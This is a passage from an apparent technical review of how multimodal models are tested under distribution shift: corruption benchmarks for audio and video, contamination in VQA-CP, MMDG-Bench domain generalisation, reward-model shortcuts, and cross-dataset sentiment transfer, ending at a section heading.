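The five-level scale comes from ImageNet-C, a 2019 image benchmark. Applying 15 corruptions at five levels each to the 3,111 clips in AVRobustBench's Kinetics set produces 75 shifted test sets with 233,325 clips in total. As with the reworded questions, this does not add independent examples.

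For added sounds, the usual dose is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the power of the original sound with that of the noise. Maharana and colleagues multiply the noise by

β = √( P_signal / (10^(SNR/10) · P_noise) )

before adding it to the clip, where P is the mean squared amplitude. Their five levels are 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 decibels. At 40 decibels, the noise has one ten-thousandth of the power of the original sound, and at 0 decibels the two are equal. If a clip has a power of 0.04 and a recording of rain has 0.01, β is 0.02 at the mildest level and 2 at the most severe. Adding the rain at a fixed volume instead would drown out quiet clips and barely affect loud ones.

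The same level is not equally severe in different benchmarks. Huang and colleagues and Maharana and colleagues both tested CAV-MAE, a model that combines sound with a video frame, on VGGSound at level 5. Rain in the audio alone reduced its accuracy to 21.8% in VGGSound-C, whereas rain in both audio and video reduced it only to 29.9% in AVRobustBench. For crowd noise, the figures are 16.9% and 47.7%. A paper should therefore state the physical settings as well as the level.

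Many papers on Kinetics50-C and VGGSound-C report only level 5, although *Smoothing the Shift* (2025) also mixes levels. A single level can't show whether a model declines gradually or fails suddenly. Yuan and colleagues summarise the whole curve by the area under it:

γ = ∫ accuracy(σ) dσ, from σ_min to σ_max

where σ is the amount of noise. They approximate the area from ten points. The result depends on the range, since extending it to noise that nobody could hear through lowers every model's score.

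### Checking that the answer survives

Severe corruption can remove the evidence for the label, and a model's failure on such an example doesn't measure its robustness. The builder therefore needs people to attempt the corrupted examples to check whether they can still identify the label.

Maharana and colleagues showed 30 volunteers 30 challenging VGGSound clips corrupted at level 5, with 20 possible labels for each. They chose the right label about 89% of the time, so most of the clips were still recognizable. This figure is not directly comparable with CAV-MAE's 35.5%, because the model had to choose among all 309 labels and the volunteers saw only a small, hand-picked sample. A second group labelling the clean versions would have shown how many of the 11% of errors came from the corruption.

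Sound effects can also give a clip a second correct label. If a dataset has a "rain" class, a clip of a barking dog with rain added fits both that class and its original label. The builder should leave out corruptions that match a class.

Kang and colleagues had annotators judge each of 19,944 versions with damaged audio or video and keep only those they could still interpret, which left 16,049. The share kept fell from 95.6% at the mildest level of damage to 63.9% at the most severe, where annotators rejected 83% of the versions with blocked regions.

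This filter makes the test fairer to the model but changes which examples remain. Suppose a model gets 90% of 100 easy examples and 60% of 100 hard ones right, for a clean score of 75%. Corruption costs it 5 points in each group, and annotators reject 20 easy and 80 hard examples as unreadable. The corrupted score is then

0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 55% = 79%

and corruption seems to have helped. The clean score on the same 100 surviving examples is 84%, which gives the correct loss of 5 points. Kang and colleagues recognise this bias and treat the losses on the four most heavily filtered corruptions as lower bounds. Recomputing the clean score on the survivors would remove most of the problem without running any model again.

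They did not apply this filter to the text versions, reasoning that these stay readable by construction. But a damaged question, like a paraphrase, can stay readable and yet ask something different, so people should answer it rather than just judge whether they can read it.

### Removing a modality is a different test

Removing the audio completely may look like the last step on the severity scale, but it changes the task. A model may recognise that a track is empty and rely on the video, while a noisy track can still push it towards a wrong answer. Kang and colleagues measure this with the difference

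accuracy with the modality missing − accuracy with the modality corrupted

If the difference is positive, the damaged input is worse than none.

The result also depends on what replaces the missing input. Yuan and colleagues overwrite parts of the measured features with zeros, either at random moments or in one continuous stretch. If a model wasn't trained with such zeros, its score can drop because information is missing or because the input differs from its training data.

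"Missing rate" has two meanings. Yuan and colleagues use it for the proportion of a clip's features that they erase. *Calibrating Multimodal Test-Time Adaptation under Reliability and Availability Modality Shifts* (2026) uses it for the share of test clips that lose a modality, from 50% to 90%, while the remaining clips stay intact. Under the second definition, the accuracy of a model that does not change during testing varies linearly with the missing rate, so testing at five rates reveals no more about the model than testing at one. For example, a model that gets 80% of intact clips and 40% of incomplete ones right scores 60% at a rate of 50% and 44% at a rate of 90%.

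### Scores with damaged sound and video

The table gives accuracy on two AVRobustBench sets, averaged over the 15 paired corruptions at level 5. The first three models were trained on the labels of the dataset being tested. The last three had no such training and match the clip to written class names.

| Model | VGGSound, clean | VGGSound, corrupted | Share kept | Kinetics, clean | Kinetics, corrupted | Share kept |
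|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAVM | 65.8 | 27.4 | 42% | 78.1 | 48.1 | 62% |
| CAV-MAE | 65.5 | 35.5 | 54% | 88.1 | 58.2 | 66% |
| EquiAV | 61.9 | 33.8 | 55% | 86.0 | 63.7 | 74% |
| AudioCLIP | 26.8 | 11.1 | 42% | 51.0 | 23.6 | 46% |
| ImageBind | 28.2 | 10.3 | 36% | 52.5 | 26.8 | 51% |
| Wav2CLIP | 24.3 | 5.0 | 21% | 52.7 | 17.3 | 33% |

A model can lose few points under corruption because its clean accuracy was low. On VGGSound, AudioCLIP loses 15.6 points and CAV-MAE loses 30.0, but CAV-MAE keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy and is still three times as accurate as AudioCLIP on the corrupted data. Maharana and colleagues therefore report both the absolute and the relative loss.

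Corrupted clips that people find easy can be hard for a model. On AudioSet, compression lowered CAV-MAE's mean average precision (a score for clips with several labels) from 49.9% to 13.8%, although the researchers found the frames clear and the sound audible. Rotating the frames by up to 35 degrees and silencing half of the audio lowered it only to 44.7%.

In SCEval, Kang and colleagues tested 14 models on multiple-choice questions. These are the scores of four of them when clean and under three of the most harmful corruptions at the highest severity:

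| Model | Clean | Words dropped from text | Noise on video | Part of audio removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2 | 72.6 | 73.6 | 78.9 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 73.6 | 64.1 | 70.4 | 71.0 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 74.5 | 63.1 | 65.4 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 64.2 | 53.8 | 48.8 | 55.8 |

The better models are not consistently more robust. Video noise lowers the scores of the six proprietary models by 11.6 points on average and those of the eight open models by 11.3. Low resolution and poor focus reduce most models' scores very little, perhaps because many of the questions don't depend on fine visual detail.

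### Whether the losses add up

AVRobustBench allows a direct comparison between the loss from corrupting video and audio together and the losses from corrupting each alone, because Maharana and colleagues also ran CAV-MAE with only one half of each corrupted pair. If corrupted video lowers a model's score by 10 points and corrupted audio lowers it by 15, one might expect corrupting both to lower it by 25.

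| | VGGSound | Kinetics |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 65.50 | 88.10 |
| Video corrupted | 56.04 | 75.46 |
| Audio corrupted | 50.48 | 81.03 |
| Both corrupted | 35.54 | 58.15 |
| Loss from video | 9.46 | 12.64 |
| Loss from audio | 15.02 | 7.07 |
| Sum of the two losses | 24.48 | 19.71 |
| Actual loss with both | 29.96 | 29.95 |
| Excess | 5.48 | 10.24 |

The losses do not add up: the joint loss is larger than the sum on both datasets, by half again on Kinetics. Counting individual clips explains how this can happen. Assume that damage never turns a wrong answer into a right one, and that a second corruption never repairs what the first one broke. Then

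joint loss − sum of single losses = J − O

where J is the share of clips that fail only when both inputs are damaged, and O is the share that fail under either damage alone. A clip of a laughing baby adds to J if the model can recognise it from the picture or the sound, since either one can replace the other. A clip that requires both adds to O, because each single loss already includes it. Under these assumptions, at least 5.48% of the VGGSound clips fail only when both inputs are damaged.

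On VGGSound-C, the joint loss is also larger than the sum of the single losses. Huang and colleagues report that CAV-MAE scores 56.2% with damaged video, 25.0% with damaged audio and 9.5% with both. Measured against the clean score of 65.5% from AVRobustBench, the single losses add up to 49.8 points and the joint loss is 56.0. The joint loss could have been at most 9.5 points larger, since accuracy cannot fall below zero. Moderate severity levels are therefore better for measuring how losses combine.

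The large loss from damaging audio also fits the dataset's content. *Audio-Visual Continual Test-Time Adaptation without Forgetting* (2026) describes VGGSound as dominated by audio and Kinetics50 as dominated by video. On Kinetics50-C, CAV-MAE scores 60.5% with damaged video, 69.4% with damaged audio, and 31.8% with both damaged.

Tests that damage one modality at a time can give the wrong ranking of methods for damage to both. READ and SuMi are test-time adaptation methods, which update a model on the unlabelled test clips as they arrive. In Huang and colleagues' results on Kinetics50-C, SuMi scores slightly higher than READ when only the video is damaged (63.9% to 63.4%) and when only the audio is damaged (71.9% to 71.5%). When both are damaged, READ leads by 35.9% to 31.7%, and SuMi does no better than the unadapted model.

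SCEval shows the opposite pattern. Kang and colleagues tested each of four models under 29 joint conditions, and only a handful of these tests gave lower accuracy than the most harmful of the combined corruptions did alone. The joint loss was therefore usually smaller than the sum of the separate losses. A model fails a question that needs both the words and the picture when either is badly damaged, which would produce this result. The filter for readable versions may also contribute.

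One SCEval result is harder to explain. With heavy noise on the video, all 14 models scored lower when the text was lightly damaged than when it was heavily damaged. Models may keep relying on text that looks mostly intact, and *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026) also reports that text dominates when inputs conflict. But SCEval's text corruptions are deterministic, so all 14 models received the same damaged sentences, and their agreement could reflect which words happened to be missing at each level. Repeating the test with several random choices of words would settle this.

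Oh and colleagues found that joint shifts also hurt four LLaVA models more than shifts in the image or the text alone. GPT-4 judged how often the models' answers beat reference answers. Their theory uses a different measure, effective mutual information (EMI), which is how strongly the model's answers depend on the image and question, minus the same quantity for the reference answers. If only the inputs shift, and the links between image, question and correct answer stay the same, then

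loss of EMI ≤ H · (√D_image + √D_text) + 8Δ^(1/4)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions differ. H depends on how varied the answers are, and Δ reflects how far the model's answers differ from the reference answers overall. The formula adds the two shifts, but it is only an upper limit, so the actual losses need not add up. It also concerns EMI rather than accuracy.

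### Audio noise that reaches the transcript

In sentiment data, the text is usually transcribed from the speech, so noise in the audio can change the text too. Yuan and colleagues include the speech-recognition errors that their audio noise causes. Transcribing the noisy audio again tests a multimodal shift and is closer to how a deployed system works. Keeping the original transcript tests a unimodal shift, which is necessary to find out how much the model depends on tone of voice.

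On SIMS v2, all 13 model versions tested averaged between 76% and 78% over the range of blur, and between 59% and 64% over the range of white noise. A model could keep its score under blur either because it handles blurred video well or because it makes little use of the face, as sentiment models often do. Replacing each clip's video with that of another clip chosen at random would show whether the model uses the video at all.

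Yuan and colleagues also trained five of the models with extra clips in which random features were missing, and conclude that this helps even against unfamiliar noise. The average changes support this for audio but not for video:

| Noise in the test | Average change, five models |
|---|---|
| Random missing features, as in training | +2.7 |
| Continuous stretch of missing features | +2.1 |
| White noise in the audio | +1.5 |
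| Park noise in the audio | +1.1 |
| Impulse noise on the video | −0.2 |
| Blur on the video | −0.4 |

Training on damaged data helps most against the same kind of damage. The same caution applies to CmIR, which Mai and Han train with noise added to its features and describe as robust to noisy inputs. A fair test of such a model needs a kind of damage that its training did not imitate.

### Artificial damage and natural shifts

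The main objection to corruption sets is that they poorly predict how a model will perform under natural shifts, such as data from a new place or source. Recordings of a new group of speakers differ in accent, topic, room and camera, and adding blur or noise doesn't reproduce these differences. The best-known evidence comes from image classification, where Rohan Taori and colleagues compared 204 models in 2020 and found that robustness to artificial changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones.

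Corruption also leaves spurious correlations in place. Blurring the video doesn't lower the score of a model that answers "2" to every counting question, so the model would look perfectly robust.

A corruption set isolates one cause and lets the builder control its severity. When a model fails on recordings from a new city, the reason could be the accents, the microphones or the topics. If it fails on clips at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels but not on the same clips at 20, the noise is responsible, and an engineer knows what to fix. Using the same clips also reduces chance variation in the comparison. If corruption makes a model lose 20 correct answers out of 273 and gain 5, the net loss is 15 answers, with a standard error of about 5. With two separate samples of 273 and a model with about 75% accuracy, the standard error would be about 10.

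Oh and colleagues offer some evidence on both sides. They tested 34 artificial shifts and 27 that they call natural, made from photographs of a different kind and questions translated into six languages. Larger shifts generally did more harm in both groups. Across all four models, the correlation between the theoretical limit and the estimated loss of EMI was 0.75 for the artificial shifts and 0.57 for the natural ones, so the limit accounted for about 56% and 32% of the variation. Even a measured distance therefore predicts the harm from a natural shift less well. They did not test whether the models that handled blur and typing errors best also handled new photographs and languages best, which is what the objection is about. GPT-4 translated the questions, so the natural text shifts are also partly artificial.

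The objection is strong against using an average over 15 corruptions to predict performance on new data, but much weaker when the corruption is the shift that users will meet, such as wind in outdoor recordings. A builder can then measure the signal-to-noise ratio in a sample of real recordings and weight the severity levels to match. If 70% of the recordings are near 20 decibels, 25% near 10 and 5% near 0, a model that scores 80%, 70% and 40% at these levels has an expected score of 75.5%, compared with 40% if only level 5 is reported.

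## Using other datasets as the shifted test and measuring how far away they are

Anyone who uses an existing dataset as a shifted test set has to check whether it is shifted, in which modality, and by how much. *FRAMES-VQA* attempts this for questions about images.

### One training set and nine test sets

The researchers fine-tuned PaliGemma-3B, a vision-language model from Google, on the 443,752 training questions of VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about photographs. They used VQAv2's 214,354 validation questions as the in-distribution test. Ten people had answered each question, and the model's answer earns full credit if at least three of them gave it, two thirds if two did, and one third if one did.

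The table shows accuracy before fine-tuning and after ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights.

| Test set | What differs from VQAv2 | Questions | Before | After | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 validation | Nothing by design | 214,354 | 54.42 | 86.29 | 31.87 |
| IV-VQA | Image: an irrelevant object is missing | 119,907 | 63.95 | 94.43 | 30.48 |
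| CV-VQA | Image: one of the objects to count is missing | 4,141 | 44.72 | 69.36 | 24.64 |
| VQA-Rephrasings | Question: new wording | 162,020 | 50.10 | 78.90 | 28.80 |
| VQA-CP | Answers: different frequencies | 219,928 | 54.29 | 86.21 | 31.92 |
| VQA-CE | Multimodal: shortcuts give the wrong answer | 63,298 | 30.68 | 71.73 | 41.05 |
| AdVQA | Adversarial: people wrote questions that a model got wrong | 10,000 | 30.46 | 49.82 | 19.36 |
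| TextVQA | Far: the model must read text in the image | 5,000 | 14.86 | 42.08 | 27.22 |
| VizWiz | Far: users' own photographs, often of poor quality | 3,173 | 16.84 | 22.92 | 6.08 |
| OK-VQA | Far: the question requires outside knowledge | 5,046 | 28.60 | 48.30 | 19.70 |

The first six shifted sets count as near and the last three as far. The terms come from detection research, where near data look like the training data but differ in meaning, and far data differ in both appearance and meaning. This definition fits the near group poorly, because a rephrased question means the same as the original. In practice, the far sets are those whose images and questions come from other sources.

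The "before" column helps separate difficulty from shift. VQA-CE consists of VQAv2 validation questions chosen because common shortcuts fail on them. The model scores 23.7 points lower on VQA-CE than on the whole validation set before fine-tuning on VQAv2, and 14.6 points lower afterward. Because the gap exists before fine-tuning, these questions are probably also harder for reasons other than shortcuts learned from VQAv2. Fine-tuning adds 32 points on VQAv2 but only 6 on VizWiz, so little of what the model learns carries over to VizWiz. It adds 27 points on TextVQA, although TextVQA is also far from VQAv2.

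### The Mahalanobis distance

To measure how far each set is from the training data, the researchers first turn every example into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes to represent it. They then calculate

S(z) = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

where z is the embedding of a test example, μ is the mean of the training embeddings, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much the embeddings vary in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance is thus the distance from the centre of the training data, measured in units of the training data's own spread. A dataset's shift score is the average over its examples.

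Suppose embeddings have two uncorrelated coordinates, with standard deviations of 10 and 1 in the training data. A test example that differs from the mean by 10 in the first coordinate has a distance of 1, because many training examples lie that far out. If it differs by 10 in the second coordinate instead, its distance is 10.

Training examples are also some distance from their own mean. Their average squared distance is nearly equal to the number of coordinates, so with 2,000 coordinates a typical training example is about 45 away. A shift score therefore means little without the score for in-distribution data to compare it with.

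The researchers take three kinds of embedding from PaliGemma:

- For the image, they mask the question and average the model's final-layer output over the image tokens, the small pieces into which it divides the picture.
- For the question, they mask the image and average over the question's tokens.
- For both together, they give the model the image and the question, average each part separately, and then take the mean of the two averages. This gives both modalities equal weight however many tokens each one has.

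They also compute embeddings with a separate image model, ViT, and a separate text model, BERT. These embeddings shift less on the far sets than PaliGemma's question and joint embeddings do, so the measured distance depends partly on which model supplies the embeddings.

### What the distance predicts

After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy tends to be lower on datasets with larger shift scores, with a correlation of −0.74 for images, −0.63 for questions and −0.78 for the two together. The differences between these correlations mean little because there are only about ten datasets, and the 95% interval around −0.74 runs from roughly −0.9 to −0.2. The image correlation also varies from −0.52 to −0.86 depending on the fine-tuning method. VizWiz is the only dataset with a clearly visible image shift and has by far the lowest accuracy, so it may account for much of the correlation.

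The correlations also don't show that distance causes the errors. Distance from VQAv2 predicts PaliGemma's accuracy just as well before the researchers fine-tune the model on VQAv2, with correlations of −0.80, −0.66 and −0.80. The distant sets have harder questions, such as those that require reading labels or knowing facts that are not in the picture.

A second measure, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the similarity of examples within each dataset with their similarity across datasets. For the fine-tuned model's joint embeddings, it is 20.10 for in-distribution data, between 20.12 and 20.20 for the three near sets tested, and 22.44 and 23.02 for two far sets, TextVQA and VizWiz. It clearly separates near sets from far ones but barely distinguishes the three near sets, even though accuracy on them ranges from 72% to 94%.

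Both measures ignore the labels. If a builder reversed the link between "movie" and negative opinions by choosing different clips for the test set, the average distance could stay almost the same while a model's accuracy fell sharply. The Mahalanobis distance can even be smaller for a shifted set than for the training data if the shifted set consists of very typical examples. This may be why CV-VQA has the lowest shift scores. All its questions ask for a count, and removing one small object changes the answer but barely changes the photograph. *FRAMES-VQA* suggests that the cause is CV-VQA's small size or problems in the dataset, but a small sample alone would not make an average over 4,141 examples low.

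The distances are more useful for finding out which modality is unusual. Among the examples with the largest joint distances, 46% have an unusual question with an ordinary image, 10% have an unusual image with an ordinary question, and 15% have both. The remaining 30% apparently have an ordinary image and an ordinary question. Some of these may be new pairings of familiar parts, a multimodal shift that checking each modality separately would miss. Others may be there only because of where the researchers set the three thresholds. A builder would have to look at the examples to tell which are which.

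### VQA-CP is barely shifted for this model

The fine-tuned model scores 86.21% on VQA-CP and 86.29% on the in-distribution questions. *FRAMES-VQA* also tests the model before fine-tuning and after five other fine-tuning methods, and the two scores never differ by more than half a point.

By contrast, *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017), which introduced VQA-CP, reported large drops in scores. Stacked Attention Networks, a model from that time, scored 52.02% on VQAv2 and 24.96% on VQA-CP. A rule that always gives the most common training answer for the question's opening words fell from 32.06% to 8.76%.

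The difference lies in the training data. Agrawal and colleagues trained the models on VQA-CP's training part, whose combinations of opening words and answer do not occur in the test part. *FRAMES-VQA* trains on VQAv2, which includes the test part's combinations. The answer frequencies in VQA-CP's test part still differ from those in VQAv2, but some of its answers are the usual ones and others are rare, so the effects on accuracy can cancel out.

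The two datasets also share questions, because Agrawal and colleagues made VQA-CP by merging VQAv2's training and validation questions and dividing them again. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (2022) notes that VQA-CP's training set consequently overlaps with VQAv2's validation set. A model trained on VQA-CP therefore needs retraining before VQAv2 can serve as its in-distribution test.

*FRAMES-VQA* has the same problem in the other direction. It tests on all 219,928 VQA-CP test questions, but VQAv2 has only 214,354 validation questions, so at least 5,574 of the test questions must come from the model's training data. The true number is probably far higher. VQAv2's training split contains 67% of the merged training and validation questions, so if both splits are spread evenly over VQA-CP, about 148,000 of the test questions were in the training data. Comparing question identifiers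 would give the exact count.

One would expect this overlap to raise the score on VQA-CP. If two thirds of its questions are familiar and the rest are about as hard as the validation questions, then

86.21 ≈ 0.67 × (accuracy on familiar questions) + 0.33 × 86.29

and accuracy on familiar questions is only about 86.2%. LoRA changes few weights, so the model may have memorised very little. Another possibility is that the validation questions were not new to it either. In a supplementary experiment, the researchers fine-tuned all the weights on a tenth of the data, and accuracy on a tenth of the validation questions rose to 95.80%, while the average over the near sets was only 60.73%. This is what one would see if those validation questions had somehow entered the training data, although other explanations are possible.

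Shift depends on both the training set and the test set. The VQA-CP test set is severely shifted for a model trained on the VQA-CP training set, but hardly shifted for one trained on VQAv2. Anyone who borrows a dataset known as an out-of-distribution benchmark needs to check which training data it was shifted from. The check should cover photographs and videos as well as questions, since one photograph usually has several questions and can appear in both sets with different ones.

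### IV-VQA contains only easy questions

The fine-tuned model scores 94.43% on IV-VQA, 8 points more than in-distribution, although IV-VQA is supposed to be harder than VQAv2. Agarwal, Shetty and Fritz (2019) built IV-VQA in *Towards Causal VQA* by removing objects that neither the question nor the answer mentions from the images and using a model to fill the gaps. To avoid ambiguity, they kept only questions that all ten annotators had answered the same way. Annotators disagree on other VQAv2 questions, and when no more than two of the ten gave the same answer, even the best reply gets at most two thirds of the credit.

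Results for three older models separate the effect of this filter from the effect of the edits:

| Model | All VQAv2 validation questions | Unanimous questions, original images | Net loss from the edits | Predictions that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN+LSTM | 53.32 | 60.21 | 0.51 | 17.89 |
| SNMN | 58.34 | 66.04 | 0.30 | 6.52 |
| SAAA | 61.14 | 70.26 | 0.68 | 7.85 |

The filter raises accuracy by 7 to 9 points, enough to explain the high score in *FRAMES-VQA*. The edits lower it by less than a point, because newly correct answers nearly offset the newly wrong ones. Accuracy therefore misses most of the changes in answers that this set can show. The CNN+LSTM model changes its answer in 18% of cases when an object that should not affect the answer is removed.

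The fair comparison is between the edited and original images with the same questions. This also applies to CV-VQA, which contains only counting questions. The three older models answer 39% to 50% of those correctly on the original images, so most of the 17-point gap in *FRAMES-VQA* could come from the question type.

Including sets like VQA-CP and IV-VQA can change which method looks more robust. FTP is a fine-tuning method that limits how far the weights move from their pretrained values. It scores 4.2 points higher than ordinary fine-tuning on the far sets but lower on VQAv2 and on the near sets overall. Ordinary fine-tuning has the higher average over all nine sets (62.6% to 62.2%), but FTP leads when VQA-CP and IV-VQA are left out (55.1% to 54.7%). SPD, which restricts only some layers, has the best average in both cases.

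### MMDG-Bench: many methods under one protocol

In *FRAMES-VQA*, one model trains on one dataset. Research on domain generalisation instead treats each place, style or source as a domain, trains on some domains and tests on another. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, compared nine training methods in this way. Their benchmark, MMDG-Bench, covers four kinds of shift:

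- Environment: the same kitchen activities filmed in three different kitchens (EPIC-Kitchens).
- Style: seven actions performed by humans, animals and cartoon characters (HAC).
- Operating conditions: vibration and sound of a motor at four speeds, from which the model has to identify faults (HUST Motor).
- Language and culture: sentiment in English and Chinese clips (MOSI, MOSEI and CH-SIMS).

One of the nine methods is the plain baseline, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools the training domains and minimises the average error. The other eight add techniques such as aligning the features of different modalities or preventing one modality from dominating. For each dataset, all methods use the same data splits, feature extractors, optimiser and training budget. Dong and colleagues tried the default settings and ten random alternatives for each method, chose between them without using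 the test domain, and averaged the results over three runs. In total, they trained 7,402 networks.

The table shows accuracy averaged over test domains. The first two rows use video and audio. The Oracle is a model trained on data from the test domain.

| Shift | ERM | Worst specialised method | Best specialised method | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchens | 59.78 | 59.37 (RNA-Net) | 64.87 (MBCD) | 71.05 |
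| Humans, animals, cartoons | 68.93 | 67.94 (NEL) | 70.95 (MOOSA) | 92.81 |
| Motor speeds | 69.90 | 69.14 (MBCD) | 78.23 (MOOSA) | 99.87 |
| Languages | 65.63 | 59.98 (NEL) | 66.60 (MOOSA) | 75.22 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that specialised methods improve only marginally on ERM and that none is best everywhere. The claim that no method is best everywhere is well supported. MBCD, for example, ranks first on kitchens and last on motor speeds. The claim of marginal improvement fits two of the four rows. On HAC, the best method leads by 2.0 points, and single-run scores have standard deviations of 1.3 to 1.6 points. But the gains of 5.1 points on kitchens and 8.3 on motor speeds are not marginal.

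Picking the best of eight methods by its test score exaggerates the gain. When Dong and colleagues repeated the action-recognition tests with newer feature extractors, the best of four specialised methods led ERM by only 0.7 points on kitchens and 1.5 on HAC. The gain could also be understated, because ten random trials may be too few for the specialised methods. Dong and colleagues' list of searched settings has five for JAT and none for ERM, which weakens their argument that a short search handicaps every method equally.

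The Oracle, like the "before" column in *FRAMES-VQA*, shows how hard the test domain is without a shift. Training elsewhere lowers the score much more on the third kitchen, where ERM scores 60.7% and the Oracle 76.8%, than on the first, where ERM scores 57.5% and the Oracle 60.2%. The first kitchen is difficult even for a model trained there, so ERM scores alone would make it look like the larger shift.

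More varied training data helped more than any change of method. Training ERM on two kitchens instead of one raised its average accuracy from 51.3% to 59.8%, and training it on three motor speeds instead of one raised it from 42.6% to 69.9%. Adding a domain also adds examples, so part of these gains may come from having more data. Training on the same number of examples from one domain and from several would separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

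The results for pretrained models again show that shift depends on the training data. CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, scores 91.1% on HAC without training on it, 20 points more than the best specialised method. Cartoon animals are new to a network trained on videos of people, but CLIP's training data very likely included them. On the kitchens, the best pretrained model reaches only 39.7%.

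### Reward models that barely need the image

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on existing datasets. A reward model scores answers according to how much people would prefer them, and developers use these scores to train other models. Each example consists of an image, a question and two answers, and the model should give the preferred answer the higher score.

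The researchers used three existing preference datasets, VLFeedback, POVID and RLHF-V. They trained a separate model on each and tested it on all three, which gives three in-distribution tests and six shifted ones. Average accuracy was 91.4% in-distribution and 68.1% under shift. The model trained on POVID got every in-distribution pair right but only 47.8% of pairs in one shifted test, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

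They then removed the images from both training and testing, and in-distribution accuracy fell by just 1.2 points on average. When they removed the images only at test time, it fell by 2.8 points. The text alone therefore nearly always indicates the preferred answer within each dataset, and even a model trained with images relies mostly on the text.

Answer length shows how such a pattern can fail to transfer. Always picking the longer answer would find the preferred one in 67.8% of RLHF-V's training pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback's and 31.5% of POVID's, so RLHF-V and POVID happen to form a reversed test for each other. Length is only part of the explanation, because the text-only models stayed accurate in-distribution when the researchers balanced it. POVID's rejected answers are good answers with false details inserted, so a model can learn to reject extra details without looking at the picture.

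To measure how much these patterns matter under shift, the researchers used each text-only model to split the shifted test sets into pairs it judged correctly and pairs it did not. The full model, which also saw the image, was on average 39.5 points more accurate on the first group. This is strong evidence that both models rely on similar cues, but the figure probably overstates the role of shortcuts, because some pairs are hard or badly labelled and two models trained on the same data will both tend to fail on them. Splitting the pairs with a second full model, trained from a different random start, would show how large a gap this effect produces alone.

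The researchers' remedy gives each training pair the weight

text-only loss / (text-only loss + full loss)

where the loss measures how badly each model judges the pair. If the text-only model has a loss of 0.9 and the full model 0.3, the weight is 0.75. If the text-only loss is 0.1 instead, the weight is 0.25. Training thus concentrates on pairs for which the text is not enough. Average accuracy on the shifted tests rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, and in-distribution accuracy fell from 91.4% to 90.2%.

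Every borrowed multimodal test should include a baseline with one modality removed. In *SURE-VQA*, a study of medical questions about images under four kinds of shift, Kahl et al. found that baselines without the image can do surprisingly well. They also found that no fine-tuning method was consistently more robust than the others.

### Transfer between sentiment datasets

Researchers can test sentiment models the same way, by training on one of MOSI, MOSEI and CH-SIMS and testing on another. *MIDG* (Li, Luo and Hu, 2025) did this for its own model, also called MIDG, and six earlier ones. The table lists their two-class accuracies alongside those of ERM in MMDG-Bench.

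| Training → test | Six earlier models | MIDG | ERM in MMDG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSI → MOSEI | 62.9–82.6 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| MOSI → CH-SIMS | 47.2–51.5 | 52.3 | 62.8 |
| MOSEI → CH-SIMS | 53.3–57.2 | 58.6 | 63.7 |
| CH-SIMS → MOSI | 54.6–59.6 | 59.8 | 60.0 |
| CH-SIMS → MOSEI | 48.1–53.7 | 55.7 | 50.6 |

Transfer between the two English datasets can work well. MIDG scores 84.0% on MOSEI after training on the much smaller MOSI, compared with 88.0% after training on MOSEI itself, though the correlation between its predictions and the labels falls more sharply, from 0.78 to 0.51. Transfer between English and Chinese is much worse. The scores of the two papers' main models differ by up to 17 points on the same transfers, so scores from different papers are not comparable even when the datasets are the same. The Oracle in MMDG-Bench reaches 73.6% on MOSEI, well below MIDG's 84.0%, so it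 is a ceiling only for that benchmark's own features and settings.

Some of these scores need no skill at all. If a model gives every clip the same label and a share *a* of the clips have that label, its accuracy is *a* and its F1 score for that label is

2a / (1 + a)

*MIDG* reports that MulT, trained on MOSI and tested on MOSEI, has an accuracy of 62.85% and an F1 score of 77.19%. The formula gives exactly this F1 score for this accuracy, so MulT almost certainly gave every clip the same label. In MMDG-Bench, SimMMDG, trained on CH-SIMS and tested on MOSI, has an accuracy of 59.88% and an F1 score of 74.91%. These scores also fit the formula exactly, and those of several other methods come close. Ranking methods by such scores is pointless, and every table of transfer results should include the accuracy of a constant answer.

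A model that gives the same answer for every clip may still have learned something useful. Its scores may rank the clips correctly but all be slightly too high, so that every score is above zero. The correlation between the scores and the labels would reveal this, as would accuracy with a threshold other than zero.

Such an offset can easily arise when datasets use different label scales. CH-SIMS labels run from −1 to 1 instead of from −3 to 3, so Dong and colleagues convert all labels to the wider scale. Errors are not comparable without a common scale either. From MOSI to CH-SIMS, MIDG has an average error of 0.61, while ERM in MMDG-Bench has an average error of 1.81. Tripling 0.61 to match the wider scale gives 1.83, so the gap is probably just a difference in units.

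Multiplying by three puts the scores on the same scale, but the two groups of raters may still judge clips differently. MOSI's clips come from online reviews, whereas those in CH-SIMS come from films, television series and variety shows, where a character can look angry without giving an opinion. Suppose the raters of one dataset score everything 0.3 points higher than those of the other would. A model that has perfectly learned the first group's standard will label as positive every clip that the second group scores between −0.3 and 0. In that case, the labelling rule has changed as well as the inputs.

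The same doubt applies to the preference datasets, whose makers chose the better answer in different ways. Part of the 23-point drop that Li, Wen and colleagues measured may come from models correctly applying their own dataset's standard.

Before testing any model, a builder can measure how often the two datasets' labelling rules disagree. People who know the training set's labelling instructions label a few hundred examples from the borrowed set without seeing the existing labels. If they agree with the existing labels on 90% of the examples, a model that follows the training rule perfectly can score only about 90%. The builder can then correct or remove the examples on which the two rules differ, or report the 90% next to the models' scores.

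## Choosing models and settings without using knowledge of the shifted test

Even a carefully built shifted test set gives misleading scores if researchers use the set, or their knowledge of how it was built, while developing a model. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* describes how this happened with VQA-CP, the re-split benchmark in which the usual answers to a question change between training and test.

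### Three practices in work on VQA-CP

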